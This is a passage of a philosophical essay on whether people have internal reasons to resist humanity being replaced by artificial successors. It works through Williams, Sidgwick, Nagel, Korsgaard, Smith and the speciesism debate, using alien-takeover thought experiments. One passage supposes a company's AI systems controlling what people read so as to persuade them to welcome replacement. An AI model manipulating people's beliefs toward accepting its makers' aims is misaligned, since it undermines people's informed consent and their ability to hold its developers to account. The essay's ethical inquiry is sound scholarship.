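A defender of humanity can also bluff, for example by telling an enthusiast for artificial minds that he has a reason to protect humanity because it is his own species. If he has thought hard about this and feels no attachment to the species, she can't honestly suggest that more thought would change his mind. His indifference may horrify her, but the husband's is horrifying too, and Williams still denies that the husband must have a reason to change.

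An opponent of replacement has a better or worse chance of finding a motive to appeal to in an enthusiast depending on how replacement would happen. If AI were going to kill people now alive, almost any enthusiast would have friends or children whose deaths he would hate, and she would not need to mention the species. Finding a motive would be harder if humanity died out gently over several generations, as Shiller proposes. None of the enthusiast's friends would die early, so she would have to rely on his caring whether there are human beings after his friends are gone, and some people don't care about that.

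A listener can ask the speaker which of the listener's own concerns is supposed to give them the reason. An optimist can name one and will reconsider if the listener turns out not to have it.

The woman can still criticise the enthusiast as callous or reckless, and he can criticise her as sentimental. They can also try to persuade each other with stories or by spending time together. Queloz argues that understanding how other people's reasons depend on their motives can show us whether they are confused or simply care about different things. If they care about different things, we should speak to them as equals, not as children who have misunderstood a game. We can still oppose them just as vigorously. The woman might understand exactly why someone wants a worthy successor to humanity and still campaign to stop him from building one.

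### Having no reason and having no choice

The two sides may fail to persuade each other. In the posthumous essay collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) warns against treating political opponents merely as people who have made a mistake in an argument. A political decision against them means that they have lost, which does not in itself mean that they were wrong.

People can be rightly subject to a policy they have no reason to accept, because whether someone may use power over them is a separate question from whether they have an internal reason to want the result. A man who cares nothing for public services, fairness or staying out of prison may have no internal reason to pay his taxes, but the state may still be entitled to collect them. Having a good argument also doesn't entitle anyone to impose its conclusion on others.

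Williams thinks the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust, and that a state must not become one of the dangers it exists to prevent. It must also meet what he calls the Basic Legitimation Demand by offering a justification of its power to every person it claims the right to coerce. Its ability to coerce them is not itself a justification. A needs a justification, for example, when A coerces B and claims that B would be wrong to fight back.

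Williams contrasts this with ancient Sparta, whose citizens openly treated an enslaved population, the Helots, as enemies. During at least one period, Spartan officials taking office renewed a declaration of war on the Helots. Sparta did not claim authority over the Helots, so it had nothing to say to them about why they should not revolt.

The basic legitimation demand does not seem to require that every subject has an internal reason to accept the justification. If it did, a few people with unusual motives could make any state illegitimate. Williams asks whether the justification makes sense *as* a justification, given the historical circumstances. Critics object that he relies on moral claims he does not acknowledge and on a suspect view of politics as consensus, but Hall (2015) argues in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* that they mischaracterise the demand. Still,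 "makes sense" is vague, and people who disagree about replacement may also disagree about which justifications of it make sense.

The demand is fairly easy to apply to a state. Suppose a government forbade its citizens to have children so that artificial beings could take over the land. It would have to justify this to the woman, and might tell her that the universe would contain more well-being. Williams says that utilitarians survey society from above to see how to improve it. The government would be describing the improvement to her without explaining why she should not resist.

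Williams was writing about states, so applying the demand to AI developers is an inference. Companies do not usually claim authority over the public. But suppose a company built systems that would displace people against their will, and said it was wrong to resist. This would be very close to the case where Williams says A owes B a justification. If the company made no such claim, it would be more like Sparta, and could hardly complain when people resisted. This would not make every kind of resistance right. People who used force against the company and said it was wrong to fight back would owe a justification too.

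The company might reply that building a product coerces nobody and that it is acting within the law. That would be a good reply for most products, but in this case the state would then have to explain to its subjects why it let a private company put their survival at risk.

Good intentions would not be enough either. In a lecture on humanitarian intervention, Williams imagines an organisation that relieves suffering in other countries. It is run by dedicated people of good judgement, funded by limitlessly generous billionaires, and strong enough to overcome opposition from any state. The remaining problem is whom it would answer to, and he does not think "the moral consciousness of humankind" is an answer. A company that sincerely built successors for the good of the universe would have the same problem, and it could not even answer to the beings it hoped to benefit until it had created them.

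A company might try to solve the problem by getting people to accept replacement. Williams holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle. If the company used its AI systems to control what people read and heard, and those systems persuaded them to welcome replacement, their agreement would not justify the company's power. But the principle is hard to apply, as Williams admits, because we have to decide what counts as power producing a belief. Someone who changes her mind after a good conversation with an AI system may simply have learned something. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle also conflicts with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from politics itself, because it is a standard for how people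 form beliefs.

Even a fair vote for replacement would differ from an ordinary political decision. Williams notes that a minority view can become mainstream quickly. People who lose an election can therefore hope to win a later one. If humanity ended, opponents of replacement could never win a later vote, and its supporters could never change their minds.

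## Does reason lead every agent to the impartial standpoint?

If sound deliberation led everyone to care impartially, an advocate of replacement would not need external reasons, blame or political power. Whatever the woman cared about at first, she could reason her way to caring about the good lives that artificial beings might have, so internalism would not be an obstacle to the impartial case. Several philosophers have argued that reasoning does lead people to impartial concern, or at least closer to it.

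Those who argue that reason leads every agent to the impartial standpoint differ about what that standpoint involves. Some argue for *impartial maximising*, which means giving everyone's good equal weight and aiming at the greatest total. Others argue only for *respect for other persons*, which means treating their interests and objections as important, for example by not harming them for one's own convenience. The case for replacement needs something close to impartial maximising, because it concludes that people should give up humanity for beings who do not exist yet. Someone who respects other persons has no obvious reason to create more of them.

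### Sidgwick's two principles

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick begins with a single life. A sensible person does not prefer a small pleasure today to a much greater one next year merely because today comes first. The good of a whole life consists of what is good at each moment, and no moment counts for more because of its date. Sidgwick then treats the lives of all human beings, or of all sentient beings, as parts of a larger whole, which he calls Universal Good. Two principles about this whole seem self-evident to him:

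1. From the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, as far as they can bring it about, and not merely at some part of it.

Sidgwick deduces that each of us is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as our own. Since he includes all sentient beings, his principles would also cover conscious AIs.

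Principle 1 ranks outcomes, whereas principle 2 is about what people should aim at. The mother who leaves her savings to her own son can accept the ranking without adopting the aim. Roger Crisp (2025) describes a more extreme case in which principle 1 could hold without principle 2. If there are no lasting selves, only moments of consciousness, there may be no actions or reasons for action either. A world with more well-being could still be better, but this would not give anyone a reason to do anything. The woman could therefore accept principle 1 and agree that a world of happy artificial beings would be better. She would need principle 2, or something like it, to conclude from this that she has a reason to help create that world.

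Sidgwick supports principle 2 by asking whether it would be morally right for someone to seek their own happiness if this would certainly sacrifice another person's greater happiness and nobody else would gain. He thinks an ordinary person would say no without hesitation. But many people who would give this answer about their own happiness would not give it about their child's. The question is also about what is morally right, and a person can answer it correctly without caring about morality.

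Sidgwick admits that common sense seems to require less benevolence than his principles do. He explains the difference by arguing that people usually do the most good by looking after those closest to them. This may be a good defence of ordinary family life, but it would not justify loyalty to humanity if artificial beings could make much better use of the Earth.

He also saw that facts about what people want cannot establish principle 2. John Stuart Mill had argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick replied that even if each person desires their own happiness, it does not follow that anyone desires the general happiness. In Williams's terms, each person's S might contain a desire for their own part of the general happiness even if nobody's S contains a desire for the whole.

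### The egoist who declines

If an egoist says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, and that his happiness is therefore good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can reply that anyone else's equal happiness must be just as good. But if the egoist says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end *for him*, Sidgwick concedes that there seems to be "no opening for any line of reasoning" that would lead the egoist to aim at everyone's happiness. We can point out that treating people well usually serves his own happiness, but this would not make him value theirs for its own sake.

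Sidgwick does not think this egoist is simply confused. He holds that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is concerned with our own life in a way that we are not concerned with other people's. He sees no way to prove that this distinction should not affect a person's ultimate aims. He also thinks that someone who finds the principle of benevolence self-evident may still hold that sacrificing their own happiness would be irrational, and he says he holds this view himself. Philosophers call the resulting conflict the dualism of practical reason.

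G. E. Moore thought this conclusion absurd. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks what an ultimate rational end "for himself" could mean. He thinks that if the egoist's happiness is worth pursuing, it must be good absolutely, and everyone then has a reason to pursue it. An egoist can reply by drawing on Williams, who distinguishes wanting something from thinking it good in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Calling something good means taking up a point of view that more than one person could share, and someone can have a purpose without doing that. Even if I think my freedom is good *for me*, it doesn't follow that my freedom is a good thing, period.

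The woman is not an egoist, but she can decline in the same way. If she said that the universe would be worse without humanity, an advocate of replacement could answer that it would contain more good with artificial beings in our place, and she would have to argue about that. If she says only that she wants there to be human beings, the advocate cannot reply in this way. Sidgwick would probably have less sympathy with her than with the egoist, because the distinction he called fundamental is between individuals, not species. Crisp notes that Sidgwick did not even think it self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to strangers who depend on us equally. But the woman's refusal works because she claims so little, whether she cares about humanity or herself.

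### Can evolution settle the matter?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think they can resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality with an evolutionary debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that we would probably hold it whether or not it was true. They first made the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012) and developed it in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which Bart Schultz has reviewed in detail.

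1. An intuition is as reliable as possible if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and we cannot plausibly explain it by a process that has nothing to do with truth.
2. Favouring oneself and one's relatives helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. We would therefore tend to believe that we have special reasons to do so even if we had none.
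3. Giving strangers' good as much weight as one's own would not have helped in this way, so evolution does not explain away the principle of benevolence.
4. We may have grasped that principle through our general ability to reason, which evolved because it solved practical problems but also lets us discover truths of no use to our ancestors, such as those of advanced mathematics.
5. We should therefore trust the principle of benevolence over beliefs in personal or partial reasons.

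If this argument succeeds, it supports impartial maximising. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are utilitarians, and they criticise Parfit for accepting personal and partial reasons.

Crisp replies that debunking arguments count no more against pure egoism than against pure benevolence. Evolution favours people who care about their relatives as well as themselves, so it doesn't explain why anyone would believe that only their own good matters. And if a belief were suspect merely because it was useful, we would have to doubt arithmetic. Even so, Crisp now has more doubts about self-interest than about benevolence. Imaginary beings on another planet who waste value for no reason seem less rational to him than beings who give no special weight to their own good. But the reason he finds undeniable is a reason to produce more happiness *other things being equal*, and he accepts that partiality to relatives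 or friends might outweigh it.

Guy Kahane (2014) presents de Lazari-Radek and Singer with a dilemma. If their argument undermines partiality, it also undermines our conviction that suffering is bad. If that conviction survives, they no longer have an argument against partiality. Losing the conviction would be a serious problem for utilitarians, because impartial concern for everyone's good gives no guidance until we know what is good or bad for anyone.

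De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that step 4 may also be wrong. Their argument requires that our ability to reason evolved as a package, so that creatures who could do advanced mathematics could also grasp moral truths. Schultz quotes them acknowledging that mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, which suggests that moral reasoning might be a separate ability too.

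An internalist can also object that debunking arguments undermine beliefs, and the woman's love of humanity is not a belief. Evolution may well explain why she loves her children, but learning this would not make her stop. Williams's formula excludes motives that depend on false beliefs, and a motive with an evolutionary origin need not depend on one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would answer that judging an act to be right brings with it a desire to do it. That would give everyone an internal reason if everyone who reasoned well made the judgement, but the egoist who declines Sidgwick's argument does not make it.

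### Standing back from one's desires

Williams criticised Sidgwick in *The Point of View of the Universe*, a 1982 essay, and again in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He thinks Sidgwick's principles express an ethical outlook, and that people who reject them disagree with Sidgwick about ethics and need not be making a mistake in reasoning. Utilitarians also have to assume that there are no other basic ethical considerations. They might recommend this assumption for its simplicity, but Williams says starting with little luggage is no advantage unless it is enough for the journey.

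Williams also discusses a more ambitious Kantian argument, meant to reach even people with no ethical commitments. A rational agent can stand back from her desires and consider whether to act on them. When she does, she takes up a standpoint that is not that of her own desires or anyone else's. This standpoint appears impartial, so it seems that she ought to look for rules that would harmonise everyone's interests.

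Williams thinks this argument treats deciding what to do as if it were deciding what to believe. If I wonder whether strontium is a metal, my question is about strontium, not me. "What should I think?" is equivalent to "What should anyone think, given this evidence?", and the true answer must be consistent with everyone else's true beliefs. But when I ask what I should *do*, I can't replace "I" with "anyone", because the action will be mine and my desires will help bring it about. Even after I stand back from those desires, I am still the person who has them. Williams concludes that "there is no route to the impartial standpoint from rational deliberation alone".

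He adds that if someone could detach herself from all her particular desires, it would be hard to see why she should want to satisfy any of them. If the woman could detach herself completely from her own hopes for humanity, she would have no more reason to care about what artificial beings wanted than about those hopes.

A critic might reply that "What should I do?" can also have a true answer, which anyone in exactly my position should reach. Sidgwick relies on such a principle. It faces the same difficulty as Scanlon's appeal to consistency in the case of the husband, because what a person loves may be part of their position. The woman and an enthusiast for artificial minds could each have reason to protect what they love, and their beliefs would be consistent even though their aims conflicted.

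Sidgwick tried to make the universe's point of view easier to live with by arguing that special affections, loyalty and truthfulness usually increase happiness, so utilitarians should encourage them. Williams objects that a loyal person does not see her loyalty as a device for producing happiness, and that it would not work as one if she did. To solve this problem, Sidgwick suggested that an enlightened few might understand the real justification and keep it from everyone else. Williams calls this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. According to Schultz, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend a version of this secrecy, though they recognise that defending it in print is paradoxical.

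A utilitarian of this kind might approve of the woman's loyalty to humanity as long as it made people look after one another, but he would want her to lose it once artificial beings could put the Earth to better use. She could not think of her loyalty this way and still feel it as she does now. He therefore cannot tell her that his view simply makes sense of what she already cares about, though this doesn't prove him wrong.

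### Nagel on the reality of other people

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) gives an argument that does not depend on Sidgwick's intuitions. Nagel starts from prudence. If I will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, I have a reason to start learning it now, whether or not I feel any desire to. To deny this, I would have to treat the present as more real than the future. Nagel thinks that people who see no reason to help others make a similar mistake about persons.

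1. I am one person among others who are equally real, so I can describe a situation fully without saying which of the people in it is me.
2. When I judge that I have a reason to do something, I accept a justification for doing it or wanting it done.
3. I must be able to make the same judgement, with the same force, when I describe the situation impersonally.
4. The impersonal description leaves out the fact that a pain is *mine*. It says only that someone is in pain.
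5. So if my pain gives me a reason to want it to stop, anyone's pain gives everyone such a reason.

We rely on a similar thought when we ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Nagel points out that a person who imagines this would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think the other person had a reason to stop.

Step 3 is the doubtful one. From an impersonal point of view, I can judge that a certain person has a reason to end his own pain without judging that everyone else has a reason to end it too. A chess player knows that her opponent is real and has good reasons to attack her king, but she still does her best to stop him. Williams makes much the same point about the Kantian argument. I can recognise that your demands are as reasonable for you as mine are for me without adopting your aims.

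Even if the argument worked, it would not establish impartial maximising. It would give everyone some reason to promote everyone else's interests, but would not settle how to combine those interests when they conflict. Nagel did not think we should add up benefits as though they all fell within one life. He later gave up the claim that every reason must be a reason for everybody. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says that someone who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but strangers don't thereby have a reason to want him to succeed. He thinks severe pain, however, gives everyone a reason to want it to end.

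On Nagel's later view, the woman would have a reason to relieve the agony of an artificial being, whatever she felt about machines. But her hope that humanity will continue, and an advocate's hope for worthy successors, might be more like the climber's ambition. The woman and the advocate would then each have a reason that the other did not share. Catherine Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, cites Nagel's remark, also from 1986, that he could stop eating in restaurants and give the money to charity, but that doing so would take an act of conversion. She uses this to illustrate how people can agree that something would be best for overall welfare and still be unable to see this as a decisive reason to do it.

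### Korsgaard on what internalism leaves open

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard argues that we cannot determine the scope of practical reason from internalism, because internalism requires only that reasons be able to move us *insofar as we are rational*. People sometimes fail to respond even to simple means-end reasoning. A man who wants to recover from an illness may know that he needs an injection but refuse it because he panics. We would not conclude that he had no reason to have it. Similarly, if a moral argument leaves someone unmoved, either it gives them no reason or they are not being fully rational, and we cannot tell which until we know what reason requires.

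Suppose reason required us to act only on principles everyone could share. Every rational person could then deliberate from this requirement, and everyone would have an internal reason to follow it. Williams accepted that someone who established this would be a kind of internalist. Korsgaard has therefore shown that internalism alone doesn't imply that some people have no moral reasons. But she still needs a separate argument that reason contains such a requirement.

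Williams examines one such argument, which starts from the needs of any agent:

1. I have purposes, and I need freedom to pursue them.
2. I must therefore insist that other people ought not to interfere with my freedom.
3. My only ground for insisting on this is that I am a rational agent with purposes.
4. Other people are rational agents with purposes too, so they have the same ground for insisting that I leave them alone.
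5. So I ought not to interfere with their freedom.

Williams accepts the principle behind step 4, that if a consideration is really enough to establish something in my case, it is enough in anyone's. He rejects step 2, because I can want other people to leave me alone without laying down any rule about it. Nor does my silence give them permission to interfere, since silence can mean permission only where there is already a system of rules. He quotes the German egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. People who already care about justice may like to think of themselves as making laws for a community of equals, but the argument gives someone who doesn't care about justice no reason to start.

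Korsgaard's own account of rationality is less abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people are rational only if general principles consistently guide their motives, and that these principles express their "practical identity", their conception of who they are. The woman might think of herself as a mother, a teacher and a human being, and loyalty to humanity could be among her principles. In later work, Korsgaard argues that anyone who values such an identity must also value the capacity to reflect and choose, both in themselves and in other people. An egoist would ask why valuing this capacity in himself commits him to valuing it in others.

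If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would show that every agent has reason to respect persons. Artificial beings who could reflect and choose would presumably deserve this respect too. But Kantians do not treat persons as interchangeable containers of well-being, so respecting someone gives us no reason to prefer a world in which somebody happier has taken their place.

### Would fully rational people agree?

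Michael Smith expands Williams's account of deliberation to try to reach reasons that everyone shares. Jason Hills's *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (2008) explains the main addition, the demand that desires be unified, which Smith also made of the man indifferent to agony on Tuesdays. People who deliberate well bring particular desires under more general ones and discard those that don't fit. Smith thinks all fully informed people who did this would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. What people had reason to do would then not depend on the desires they started with.

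Richard Joyce largely accepts Smith's account of what reasons are but denies that reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he thinks the desires people finish with depend on the desires they start with, just as two novels remain different after their inconsistencies are removed. Joyce concludes that moral claims are false because they imply that some reasons apply to everyone, and he thinks no such reasons exist.

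Hills objects that rationality does not require people to unify their desires. Someone might like greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. He could come to like dogs in general, but he would not be irrational if he disliked Scottish terriers. Conflicts between desires need not be faults either. If a man has five dollars and wants to give five dollars to each of two charities, he has to choose, but he would not be better off wanting to help only one.

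The woman loves particular people, languages and traditions. She might unify these attachments into a love of humanity or a love of all conscious life, or she might leave them as they are. Coherence alone does not favour any of these options. Smith's ideal deliberators might also agree on something other than impartial maximising. For example, they might all want parents to favour their own children, since being someone's parent is one of the circumstances a person can be in.

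Smith could say that real disagreements prove little, because no actual person is fully informed or perfectly coherent. But then we have no clear evidence that ideal deliberators would agree, and the evidence we have is discouraging. Crisp points out that disagreement among equally capable philosophers has always been widespread, and he thinks they should therefore suspend judgement on their own positions.

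### Impartiality as a way of having reasons

Alan Thomas suggests that Williams's critics have looked for impartiality in the wrong place. Like Williams, he doubts that pure reason can supply reasons for action. But he thinks that people who grow up in a society acquire a central disposition to hold reasons that they could defend to reasonable people. In his view, this disposition affects how all their motives enter their deliberation, rather than being one more motive in their S to weigh against a wish for money or a love of music. Thomas compares it with a principle that scientists take for granted while they test their other beliefs, but that later scientists may replace.

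This proposal fits what Queloz says about motives that shape deliberation without appearing in it. It also lets us criticise the husband more effectively. We can tell him that he could not defend his conduct to his wife, and if he has the disposition Thomas describes, this should bother him even if he has no particular wish to be kind. If he lacks it, Williams's original problem remains. Thomas speaks only of people in whom society has instilled this disposition, so his proposal would explain why a certain kind of impartiality is very common, but it would not show that reason leads every agent to it.

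This impartiality is also modest. Thomas says the disposition does not determine what a person's reasons must be. The woman could tell a reasonable listener that she wants her people and their languages to continue, and a listener with loyalties of his own would understand. She would find it much harder to defend cruelty to conscious machines, especially if the machines could take part in the conversation. Williams doubted that we would need to form a single moral republic with creatures very different from ourselves. He suggests that a nonaggression treaty might be enough if all we share with them is a need to live.

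Beings whom nobody has created can't be included in a treaty or a conversation. We can imagine what future people would say to us about climate change, because there will be people who have to live with what we did. But if the woman's generation and those after it never build conscious machines, no machines will ever exist to whom they owe a defence of that choice.

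## Is special concern for humanity a prejudice?

Sound deliberation removes motives that depend on false beliefs. If the woman loves humanity only because of a false belief, her love gives her no reason to refuse replacement, and an advocate could answer her by correcting the belief. Critics of *speciesism* (giving more weight to the interests of one's own species) call it a prejudice like racism. Racists usually believe false things about the people they look down on, so the comparison suggests that people who favour humanity are also mistaken about something.

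Williams examines this charge in the essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He thinks the confusion lies mainly with the critics.

### Important to whom?

People who favour human beings might believe that we matter more than other creatures from the point of view of the universe. Most Renaissance humanists did believe this. Some praised man as the most perfect being in creation and Luther thought him hideously fallen, but they agreed that God was centrally concerned with our condition. Williams thinks that people who conclude from the size of the universe that human life is insignificant also assume a cosmic scale of importance, but place us very low on it.

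In Williams's view, there is no scale of importance independent of any point of view. Human beings are important from one point of view, ours. Someone who rescues a child before a dog may think only that human beings matter more *to us*, without thinking that they matter more absolutely.

If Williams is right, some enthusiasts for succession falsely believe that the universe wants it. According to Vox, Faggella told his symposium that people could tie their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He describes it as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. If the universe has no preferences, a person who welcomes successors only because they think the universe wants them has no reason to welcome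 them.

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that opponents of speciesism can say that suffering is bad, and that its badness gives everyone a reason to relieve it, without believing in a cosmic order. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a partial defence of Williams, Grau (2016) answers that this is a claim about external reasons, which Williams had attacked elsewhere. But Savulescu is right that the claim doesn't require belief in a cosmic order, so Williams's remarks about cosmic importance do not refute it.

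The woman can accept it anyway. She can agree that an artificial being's pain is as bad as a human being's and still care more about human beings. Jaquet, who opposes speciesism, describes a view of this kind in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*. According to this "indexical" speciesism, human beings owe special consideration to one another, as parents do to their children, but don't have a higher moral status than anyone else.

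### "It's a human being"

Critics also complain that people who favour humans give no reason for doing so. To them, "she's one of us" sounds no better than "he's white". Williams replies that few racists or sexists have actually thought a person's race or sex was enough by itself to justify discrimination. At first they discriminated without explaining themselves. When they had to offer a justification, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or morally weaker. Such claims would at least have been relevant if true, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the system going.

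We don't treat "it's a human being" in this way. We talk openly of human rights, and if we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking what else is true of them. We also don't seem to be relying on some further fact, such as that humans have languages and literatures. If someone said that creatures with culture matter more, Williams would ask why culture matters more than the amazing things that insects do. They could reply that culture is simply better, which appeals to cosmic importance again, or that *we* value it more, which expresses the preference they set out to justify.

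Deliberation therefore has something to correct in the usual kind of racism, but it may have nothing to correct in a preference for human beings. Williams admits that this doesn't show the preference is innocent. A critic could say that it is a prejudice so deep that we cannot even invent excuses for it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, doubt that we value human beings as such. If we learned that the people in the burning building were permanently unconscious, it would be much less plausible that we should mobilise everything we have to save them. And if we could save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with the mental life of a person, they think we would have to save the alien. They conclude that Williams's example moves us because we assume that those inside are *persons*, meaning roughly rational, self-aware beings.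 But they find it plausible that we may choose the human when one human person and one alien person are trapped.

These cases separate concern for persons from loyalty to humanity, which normally go together. Much of what feels like loyalty to humanity is concern for persons, and it would extend to artificial persons if there were any. But some loyalty seems to be left over. Grau cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, a practice that concern for persons does not explain.

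### The observer who takes on all suffering

A critic may not need to find a false belief. We already think that suffering is bad, but we feel it less when the sufferer is far away or unlike us. Many utilitarians, including Peter Singer, use the model of an ideal observer who knows of all suffering and cares about it equally. On this view, trying to see things as the observer does would correct a bias in a sympathy we already have. This argument would be very useful to an advocate of replacement because it starts from something in almost everybody's S.

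Williams objects, first, that even if the observer can tell us which outcomes are better, it is unclear what we should do about them. Animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, for example, but Williams thinks there is "something altogether crazy" about the idea that we should police nature to prevent it. Second, he says that taking on every creature's pain as vividly as our own, even for a few seconds, would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet if they could. He thinks we can extend our sympathies to other animals and have reasons to, but that we could not care equally about all suffering and stay sane.

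Singer and Savulescu both reply that this observer fits only *negative* utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. Singer has never held that view. An observer who also felt the world's pleasures would want to destroy the world only if its suffering outweighed them, and Singer says only an extreme pessimist would assume that it does.

Grau thinks Williams chose the simplest version of the model because he believed his point applied to every version. Grau compares it with a question from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to create a world in which everyone was happy in the end, and Alyosha says no. Grau suggests that a decent person who really took on the world's suffering would find little consolation in its pleasures.

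This may well be true, but it does not show that the world is bad on balance. We don't treat a confession signed under torture as a considered judgement. For the same reason, though, what would move a person in the observer's state is no guide to what the woman would want after sound deliberation.

An observer who counted only suffering would see no value in the happiness of humanity's successors. He would want humanity gone and nothing that could suffer put in its place. The advocate of replacement needs an observer who also counts happiness, and the nightmare is a much weaker objection to that observer. Williams has to rely instead on the difference between ranking outcomes and knowing what to aim at.

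### Four kinds of alien

There could be a point of view that was neither ours nor the universe's, since other creatures might have opinions about us that we could respect. Williams therefore ends his essay by imagining that such creatures arrive.

If the visitors come to destroy or eat us, Williams thinks the case is ethically easy. Robert Nozick had suggested that people who claim the right to eat less intelligent animals would have to let themselves be eaten by much cleverer visitors. Williams says it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights, and that we would defend ourselves, like Stirner facing the tiger.

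Other aliens are kind but revolting. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher might remind us that their benevolence matters morally and their looks do not. But suppose they also want, without aggression, to make the rest of the world more like themselves. Then good intentions on both sides may not be enough for us to live together.

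The managers come next. They are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes societies unstable, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Williams expects human beings to split into collaborators and resisters over this. The resisters will say "Defend humanity", which he regards as an ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species, much as a Basque separatist appeals to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks we rely on this loyalty all the time but never have to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to membership of its own species. The principled collaborators will appeal instead to moral principles that humans share with the aliens. Even if such principles exist, they may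 not settle how two very different species should live together, and it might be best for the species to keep apart. But if they must live together, and the aliens are right that our prejudices cause injustice, the collaborators will have to agree that we should give up those prejudices.

Finally, the aliens might study our history and conclude that we are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until they remove us. Williams asks what the principled collaborators could say if the aliens did conclude this, though he does not claim that wise aliens would. The collaborators have already agreed that favouring human beings is a prejudice, so they could not rule out that their own reluctance to disappear is one too.

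### "Which side are you on?"

Williams thinks no further argument is possible here, and that people can only ask one another, "Which side are you on?" Singer, whom Grau quotes, replies, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove humanity. But he says that if one did, we should reject our tribal instinct and accept the verdict.

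Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, which he treats as a source of reasons separate from morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether *impartial morality* would allow us to resist. Self-interest would also give people little reason to resist a gentle extinction like the one Shiller proposes. On the moral question, Savulescu comes close to Shiller's conclusion. He writes that we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

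Williams's question does not prove that the resisters are right. Someone can answer "theirs", and Williams, on his own theory, cannot insist that this person has a reason to answer differently. He denies that we can settle the choice from a neutral standpoint. Singer assumes that everyone has reason to join the side that is right, which an internalist would not grant. Williams's question can remind someone who loves humanity of a motive she has, but it would be no more persuasive to a person without that motive than "she is your wife" is to the husband.

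Williams also moves quickly from the managers to the aliens who would remove us. A collaborator might agree to give up every preference for her own species and still object to being killed, on the ground that nobody may kill persons of any species against their will. This reply is open to people who believe in respect for persons, but not to someone who only wants the best total outcome. It rules out removing us by force, but it is a much weaker objection to the species slowly dying out while every living person is left in peace.

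### Would the same defence protect racists?

Most people who accept Williams's account of loyalty will worry that racists could use it too. Savulescu asks us to imagine racists who offer no theories about intelligence and simply favour their own race, as Williams says we simply favour humans. The two attitudes would then have the same structure. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. This seems right as an interpretation of Williams, but such a racist is possible, and correcting any false beliefs he has would not remove his loyalty either.

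Pugh and colleagues think that partiality is justified only when the attachment is valuable. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and my brother on the other, I may save my brother. But I could not defend saving one stranger over two by saying that he belonged to my race. They tentatively suggest that our attachment to other human beings is valuable because we share, with them alone, the history in which our species developed the capacities that make us persons. They think this would justify only weak partiality, which would apply after we had met our duties to persons of every kind. They also accept that if the suggestion fails, favouring humanity may be a bias on a par with racism. It is not clear that the suggestion succeeds, because nations and ethnic groups have shared histories too.

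An internalist should admit that some very bad motives do not depend on false beliefs. On Williams's view, a man who has all his facts right and still cares only about white people may have a reason to favour them. We can still call him vicious and stop him from acting on that reason. Most actual racists, however, have some of their facts wrong. A white nationalist may say that he only wants his people to continue, but he usually believes that neighbours of other ancestry could not carry on what he loves. In fact, their children can learn the language and look after the graves as well as his own can.

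An advocate could say something similar to the woman about artificial minds. If she still wants *human beings* to carry things on, her loyalty has the same structure as that of the racist who has his facts right. But the two loyalties affect others differently. Racists wrong people who exist and can object, whereas the woman's loyalty has injured no one if humanity continues and nobody creates its successors. If she used it to justify tormenting artificial beings that already existed, the comparison with racism would be fair.

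Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, offers a different defence of people who favour humans. Samuel Director quotes his account of prejudice in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. According to Kagan, people are prejudiced if they hold a view on evidence that they would not otherwise accept. Racists do this when they believe weak evidence about intelligence. Someone who finds it intuitively obvious that human interests count for more, and who also trusts moral intuitions on other subjects, is not prejudiced in this sense.

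Director adds that neither side of the debate over speciesism can reasonably call the other prejudiced, because informed and sincere philosophers disagree about it. He takes prejudice to involve irrationality, disregard of evidence and bad intentions. But he claims only that these three features are enough to make a belief prejudiced, while his argument needs every prejudice to have them. That doesn't seem to be true, since people can pick up a bias from their parents without any bad intentions.

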